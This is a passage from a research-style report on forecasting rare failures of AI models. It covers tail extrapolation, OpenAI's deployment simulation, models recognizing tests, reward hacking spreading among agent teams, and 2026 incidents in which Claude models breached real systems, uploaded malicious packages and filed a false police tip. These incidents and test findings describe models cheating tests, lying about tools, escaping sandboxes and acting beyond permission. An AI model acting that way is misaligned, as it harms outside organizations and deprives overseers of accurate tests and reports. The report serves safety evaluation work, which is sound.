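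The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per query and counting every answer that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47. Sometimes only the larger set contained a query that produced the harmful answer more than half the time, and the method predicted this in 75 percent of those cases. Angell and colleagues have since replaced the exact-sentence measure with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, and used extreme value theory to forecast the worst case among unseen queries.

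The line's advantage was smaller in a test of misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of background instructions. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and the bell curve's by 12. But developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test set have made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for the line and 18 for the bell curve.

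Most of these forecasts covered no more than a thousand times as many queries as the test. If a model receives a billion queries, forecasting its behavior from a test of 1,000 requires a million-fold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to such scales, because the line on a logarithmic plot would only have to be about twice as long. But a trend that looks straight over a thousand-fold range may still bend beyond it.

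### Rare kinds of query

The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release to meet this condition, but note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. Hilton warns that rare failures can become much more common when conditions change. If a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032, tests set in 2026 might produce no near misses from which to extrapolate.

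A forecast can fail even when the test queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution, because the test set may be too small to include the worst kind of query. Suppose that kind makes up 1 query in 1,000. A random test set of 250 has a 78 percent chance of containing none, while 2,050 queries in use have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none and that kind is much riskier than the others, the line describes only the others and the forecast is too low.

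Schwarzer and Niekum found the same direction of error on real conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of messages people sent to a chatbot, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times lower than the highest probability among another 2,050 prompts from the same source. They chose that example to show a large error, though eight of the 40 prompt sets they examined for that model had larger underestimates.

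The queries in the chemical and biological tests were probably more alike, since one model wrote all the queries for a substance from the same instructions. That may be why underestimates were less common in those tests.

Some of the difference comes from how the method estimates rarity. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as about a 1-in-1,000 score, but chance often makes the highest score rarer than that. Averaged on a log scale, its rarity is about 1 in 1,800. The line therefore tends to climb too quickly, and Schwarzer and Niekum show that this usually makes forecasts too high when the tail is exponential. A missing kind of query can easily outweigh this bias, so the bias should not be treated as a safety margin.

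Changing how the line is drawn cannot recover information that the test set lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of training tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test set. The training rule blocks changes that would improve the forecast by raising a task's risk.

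In a game in which the model must not reveal a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training to lower the risk reduced that error by a factor of less than 6. On toxic prompts, this training typically reduced the error by a factor of only 3.3 for the model in the example above. The model also cannot learn directly about a kind of failure that is missing from all the training tasks.

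### How much the worst mistake might cost

An elicitation probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far wrong a forecast can be at the high end, but the cost of a mistake has no upper limit. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, December 2026) examines the estimated costs of mistakes in 25,400 coding-agent sessions at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

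The most expensive 10 percent of sessions accounted for 57 percent of the total cost, and the most expensive 1 percent for 20 percent. Under an exponential distribution, those shares would have been about 33 and 6 percent. The Pareto and cutoff Pareto distributions fit much better. The Pareto has a heavy tail, in which each tenfold increase in cost makes sessions rarer by the same factor. The cutoff Pareto starts out similarly but falls off faster at high costs.

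Both distributions describe the existing sessions well, but their forecasts diverge for 10,000 times as many sessions, or 254 million. The costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about $760,000 under the ordinary Pareto. The same problem arose with the imaginary river, where one record was compatible with three values of ξ, but here the estimates differ by a factor of 76.

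Knowing why costs might level off would help more than fitting the same data again. If an agent can spend at most $10,000 and can't delete anything without a backup, those limits are a reason to expect its costs to follow the cutoff curve. There may be no such reason for an agent with access to a company's live database. Giving agents wider permissions could also change the tail, so past sessions would no longer come from the same distribution as future ones.

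The shape of the tail also affects how to interpret reports that new models misbehave less often. Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke argue that tests and training mostly target common mistakes that do little harm. If a few severe incidents cause most of the harm, total harm can rise even while the number of mistakes falls. A forecast of how often an agent will fail therefore needs a separate estimate of how much harm its failures will cause.

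### Learning about strong winds from moderate ones

Moderate events can be more useful when forecasters know the conditions in which each one occurred. Baggio and Muzy compared two neural networks that forecast strong wind and heavy rain up to six hours ahead at weather stations in southeastern France. Both used the same inputs, including recent measurements and the output of physics-based weather models. One network learned only whether each measurement passed a chosen threshold. The other learned to predict the whole distribution of wind speed or rainfall, which the researchers used to calculate the chance of passing the threshold.

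Recording only whether each wind measurement passed a threshold discards most of the information about rare events. If 1 measurement in 200 passes, a network trained on this record has few positive cases to learn from, and it treats a wind just below the threshold the same as a calm day. A network that predicts the whole distribution of wind speeds learns from every measurement.

Suppose wind speed varies around the day's predictable level with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 4. On a day with a level of 0, the chance of the wind exceeding 4 is about 1 in 32,000. On a day with a level of 2, the chance is 2.3 percent, or about 700 times as high. A forecaster can learn what raises the level from 0 to 2 without observing any winds above 4.

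Baggio and Muzy scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. The table shows how much lower the network that predicted the whole distribution scored.

| Event | Share of hours | Improvement 1 hour ahead | Improvement 6 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| Very strong wind | 0.5% | 47% | 42% |
| Heavy rain | about 4% | 8% | 11% |
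| Very heavy rain | about 0.4% | 28% | 39% |

The advantage grew as the events became rarer, as Baggio and Muzy had predicted from a simplified mathematical model. In that model, the forecaster knows the true shape of the distribution, which is never true for real weather. But for rain, three different families of curves gave similar results. For wind, Baggio and Muzy used a curve with a separate parameter for the weight of the tail, unlike the bell curve in the study of British wind forecasts.

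The training data included examples of these rare conditions. Only 0.2 percent of measurements exceeded the highest wind threshold, but that was still about 7,000 of the 3.5 million training samples, many of them presumably from the same storms. The results therefore don't show how well the method would predict winds stronger than any in the training data.

Using all the data worked best for weather, while for language models the ten highest scores gave better forecasts than a curve fitted to all of them. Ordinary days improved the French forecasts because each wind speed was linked to the weather that preceded it, which showed which conditions strengthen the wind. The log-normal baseline used only the queries' scores. Its hundreds of harmless queries mainly determined the middle of the curve, so the forecast for the worst query depended on the tail following the same curve.

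## How well do pre-release tests predict what language models do in use?

Companies test a language model before releasing it, but few of the test prompts are typical of ordinary use. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the tests usually consist of handwritten prompts, invented scenarios, and real user messages that testers chose because they were difficult, dangerous or hostile. These stress tests can show whether a model copes with the worst requests testers have thought of, and whether it copes better than the previous model. But their scores, like a red team's success rate, don't show how often the model will misbehave in use.

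OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, builds one of its tests from real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, warns that error rates on such prompts are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. Figures from Williams and colleagues for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, show how large the difference can be.

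| Type of unsafe reply | Rate on hard prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies | Hard-prompt rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The model failed more often on the hard prompts about violence than on those about sexual content, but in use, unsafe sexual content was eight times as common as unsafe violent content. Multiplying all the test rates by the same number would therefore not give the rates in use. The hard prompts about extremism produced no unsafe replies, although the model did give unsafe replies about extremism in use.

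### Replaying past conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to estimate these rates before release, which it calls deployment simulation. It replays past user conversations with the new model:

1. Developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
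3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Developers settle the list of misbehaviors and freeze the graders, which are language models with fixed instructions for labeling each reply.
5. The share of replies that the graders flag becomes the forecast.
6. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and developers compare the results with the forecast.

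Freezing the graders stops developers from changing the definition of misbehavior once they know the outcome, but the graders can still be wrong. If a grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the measured rate will match even though both are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, of which eleven were harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, programming agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the measured rates cover only part of the models' use.

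The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test, because the researchers registered them before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set before the model's release in March, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, a day before they first inspected the results. The main analysis uses the second set, which was still blind to the outcomes but came after the release. For the earlier models, the researchers made their forecasts retrospectively.

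### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well simulation and hard prompts predicted this for the nine categories of harmful content that both methods covered. Over three releases, there were 27 changes to predict, and in 13 of them the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of those 13 (92 percent) and hard prompts for 7 (54 percent).

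Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test couldn't show a change. This is a weakness of hard prompts, but it also means the comparison depends on very few cases. Only four of the 13 large changes were in GPT-5.4, the one model with blind forecasts, and simulation got all four right. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and hard prompts 9 times, both little better than chance.

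OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviors are hundreds of times as common as others in every model. Assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model also gives a high correlation. Based on the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for this assumption.

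Contrary to what Williams and colleagues had predicted, simulation did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to simulation would occur about 66 percent of the time. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

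| Misbehavior | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor, an increase that assuming unchanged rates would have missed. But it was off by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The overall score depends heavily on a few such categories, and simulation would have scored better than the assumption of unchanged rates if the fabricated facts category had been excluded.

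In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, simulation came closer to the actual rate than assuming no change did in 8. In the other 9, it came closer in only 3. The first comparison favors simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. Simulation can still be useful even if it is no more accurate on average, because a developer who assumes unchanged rates will never be warned of a change.

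Simulation compared more favorably with hard prompts at predicting rates. Williams and colleagues converted hard-prompt scores into expected rates by fitting a line to the results for earlier models. Simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories, and its average score was better by a margin that was barely statistically significant. But the researchers had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation.

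### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the new model meets a different mix of conversations after release, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own period of use. If F is the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and A the actual rate, then

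F / A = (F / S) × (S / A).

The first ratio, F / S, measures the effect of using older conversations, since F and S use the same model and simulation. The second, S / A, measures the effect of the simulation, since S and A come from the same model and period. These effects can cancel. If the old conversations double a rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

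The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation's main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve users. They have since fixed this, but haven't yet shown that the fix makes new forecasts more accurate.

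The mix of conversations also affected the rates, which often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, although some of the weekly variation came from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions.

The audit for new misbehavior has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later simulated that release, but the behavior was fairly common and they already knew it existed. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new misbehavior. They assumed that the audit catches any misbehavior that occurs at least 10 times in such a sample. If so, it is unlikely to have missed one that occurs more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies.

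### When a model recognizes a test

Unlike a river, a language model might behave differently because it is being measured. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to think about the difference and act on it, which a model can lack even if it has the ability.

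Williams and colleagues measured both GPT-5.2's ability to recognize tests and its tendency to reason about being tested or monitored. To measure the ability, they showed a separate copy of the model a whole conversation and asked whether it was a test. To measure the tendency, they used another program to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about how people would grade or monitor it.

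| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

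In each conventional test, the model classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the conversations as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, then tests and real use are different operating regimes. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1 percent of conversations that it takes for tests and in 1 percent of the others. If it recognizes every test, testers will measure a rate of 0.1 percent. If it also mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be

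0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.955%,

almost ten times as high. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. Reweighting them wouldn't help much either, because it requires test cases that the model takes for real use, and there are hardly any. The least recognizable set in the study had 360 questions, of which the model took four for real use.

It is less clear how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by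 Knecht and colleagues in which the awareness that models expressed in their reasoning had little effect on what they did. Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead misbehave in a test because it assumes that its actions there have no consequences.

A model may recognize a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. In the table, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test while doing mathematics problems, but when asked, it identified almost all of them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of every model they examined, although the models seldom mentioned being tested.

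### Can models recognize a replay?

The rates for real and simulated use were nearly equal, at 5.38 and 5.12 percent, which is good evidence that replaying a conversation doesn't by itself make it look like a test. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and the older model's style could affect whether the conversation looks like a test.

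Li and colleagues tested this with six models. They removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation, had another model write replacements, and asked that model whether the conversation was a test. However many messages they replaced, the identity of the original model explained between 8 and 11 percent of the variation in the answers. Every model rated conversations that began with one of Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use. These results show that regenerating the last few replies leaves traces of the original model, though not that models can recognize a replay.

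Newer models are also better at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations, and measured how often each model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

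Another developer has begun to compare its tests with real use in a similar way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in each setting. The rate was about the same in tests as on real users' prompts, except in a test of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at a higher one when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested it. Apollo concluded that, given the model's awareness of being tested and the short time available for testing, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

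### Simulating the tools an agent uses

Replaying a chat requires only text, but replaying a programming agent's work also requires a system where the model can read files, run commands and contact other computers. Those files and computers may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the harm developers want to forecast.

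Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's own employees. This model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a collection of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services. To test how realistic the simulations were, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. That model chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

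OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal programming tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. The judge chose Astra's simulated continuation 42.6 percent of the time, so the simulation was somewhat easier to recognize than before.

Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of its replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. Astra may have detected flaws in the simulation, or it may mention being tested more often than other models do. Astra's rate in real use would help distinguish these explanations, but the original conversations came from a mix of other models. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags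 than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain Astra's better result, though Astra could have recognized some tests without mentioning them.

### What old conversations leave out

A replay can reveal only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a less than 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. OpenAI says its own experiments could detect failures only down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on stress tests for rarer ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could make some of these rarer failures detectable.

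Old conversations also reflect what people asked of older models. If a new model can manage a project for a week without help, users will start giving it such projects, but no earlier conversation will contain one. Sampling more old conversations won't help forecast how the model will handle them. The four models in the study were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden change in what models can do.

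The method also simulates only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or how the conversation would continue. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about misbehavior that graders could find in a single reply.

Some graders depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, they count a statement as a fabricated fact only if the model indicates in its reasoning that the statement is false, then presents it as true. A model that stopped including such indications would seem to fabricate less, both in the simulation and in use. This is a practical concern because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

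### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used for their toxic prompts. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 64 percent of the time.

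Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds of those sampled contain at most two user messages, and about 3 percent contain only a greeting.

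These old, short chats predicted the six kinds of misbehavior most closely linked to agent work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have completed a task, much less accurately. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

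Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. The judge may have favored OpenAI's models, but that wouldn't explain why the two rankings agreed.

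Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the match. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making up facts or agreeing too readily, in which case the match is weak evidence about rare, serious faults. They don't know which explanation is correct.

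## What do tests show about high-stakes situations they cannot reproduce?

Developers most need to know how a language model behaves when a mistake could do serious damage, but these situations are the hardest to test. If testers give an agent access to a hospital's live database to see whether it deletes anything, they risk causing the harm they want to prevent. They can test it on a copy of the database instead, but models recognize most conventional tests and may behave differently in them. Other situations have no precedent to copy. For example, there were no records of large groups of agents sharing files and working unsupervised for hours until companies let them do so.

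High-stakes agent work is largely untested, so testers have to infer how a model will behave in it from how the model behaves in other situations. That inference works only if the model behaves much the same in both.

### Agents alone and in teams

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents that follow a rule when working alone also follow it in a team. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected every correct solution. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code designed to get past the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, all running the same OpenAI model, 7 percent wrote such code.

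Agents working in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether each had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. If agents saw an accepted cheat in 1 percent of a company's tasks and worked alone on the rest, the overall cheating rate would be 7.9 percent, only slightly higher than the rate for agents working alone.

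A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it, so working in a team was not enough to cause the change. In this experiment, the change depended on a sentence that few testers would have thought to vary.

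Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that other agents treat an accepted cheat partly as permission and partly as an example of code that passes.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating didn't always carry over to new work. In networks of 256 agents, it spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

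### Tests that turned out to be real

In 2026, several staged tests accidentally reached real systems, which gave researchers evidence they could not have collected on purpose. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this discrepancy to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

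In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all scanners run by security companies, installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded that company's user records and deleted a user account.

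Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts. That rate is weak evidence about the risk when a model has internet access, because an automated scan found signs of such access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately left internet access on in its own exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

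Less serious cases occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

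Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police tip form with a false claim to have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behavior. This prevents similar accidents but makes the tests less like real use.

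### What simulations of the incidents can show

To study why the models went ahead with the harmful plan, Anthropic restarted the recorded runs at key moments with edited evidence. The table shows how often two of the models continued with the plan.

| Model | What the researchers added | Share that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
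| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. At the moment shown in the table, they raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as without them. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of runs. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was real, and it stopped because of evidence that it lacked permission. A test that varied only how realistic the target looked would have missed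 the effect of that evidence.

Anthropic also built new simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. Every time a model took such an action, it had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake.

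These percentages can't be read as rates for real situations. Let r be the chance that a model takes a real situation for a simulation. Then

rate of harm in real situations = r × (rate when it assumes a simulation) + (1 − r) × (rate when it assumes reality).

The simulations help estimate the first of the two rates, but they can't measure r, because r describes how the model interprets real situations. The PyPI incident suggests that r can be high even for a model that can tell real situations from simulated ones. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions.

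The second rate may not be zero, even though no model in the simulations caused severe harm while describing everything as real. Mythos 5 was about as likely to go ahead after acknowledging that its target might be real as it was otherwise, so its written beliefs may not have controlled its actions.

The simulations might also exaggerate the danger. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in real use. If a model recognizes a test, the measured rate of bad behavior can be too high or too low. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize the test. More simulations of the same kind won't settle that question.

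### Whether improvements carry over

A model can improve in one kind of test and remain unsafe in another. Anthropic tested eight models on the hacking exercise and on a set of programming and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a closed computing environment.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
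| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate. But a developer with only the sandbox results would have picked Mythos 5.1 as the safest model, and it caused severe harm in a third of the hacking runs.

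Training a model on cases like those in a test can similarly raise its score on that test without improving its results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026. Broader training carried over better. When they taught a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training material was quite different from the test.

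Developers can also miss the value of broad training if their tests don't cover the conditions where it matters. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a job was impossible and one without. The version without these tasks did slightly worse in the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic's staff found that version much more usable, and the company released it. After the incidents, Anthropic found that a version trained with a broader set of such tasks was much less prone to explaining away evidence, and it now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

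New tests keep finding new faults. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on tests in which models had resorted to blackmail, but it also describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include the conditions of this year's hacking incidents. Like a bank's stressed value-at-risk, which is based on a past crisis, these tests may not cover the next one.

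### An argument for untested situations

A developer still has to decide whether to use a model in situations that the developer can't test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the case for using its own models. One part covers what it calls misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model uses its access to an organization's systems to tamper with them or with the organization's decisions. Examples include sabotaging safety research and hiding a back door in code.

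The argument consists of eight claims. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in certain contexts is low.
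5. Anthropic is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. It is somewhat likely to prevent such harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. It has considered enough of the ways in which harm could occur.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low.

Much of the argument depends on the first claim. Suppose testers start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that they would notice the fault with probability D if it existed. If a sound model never shows signs of the fault, Bayes' rule gives

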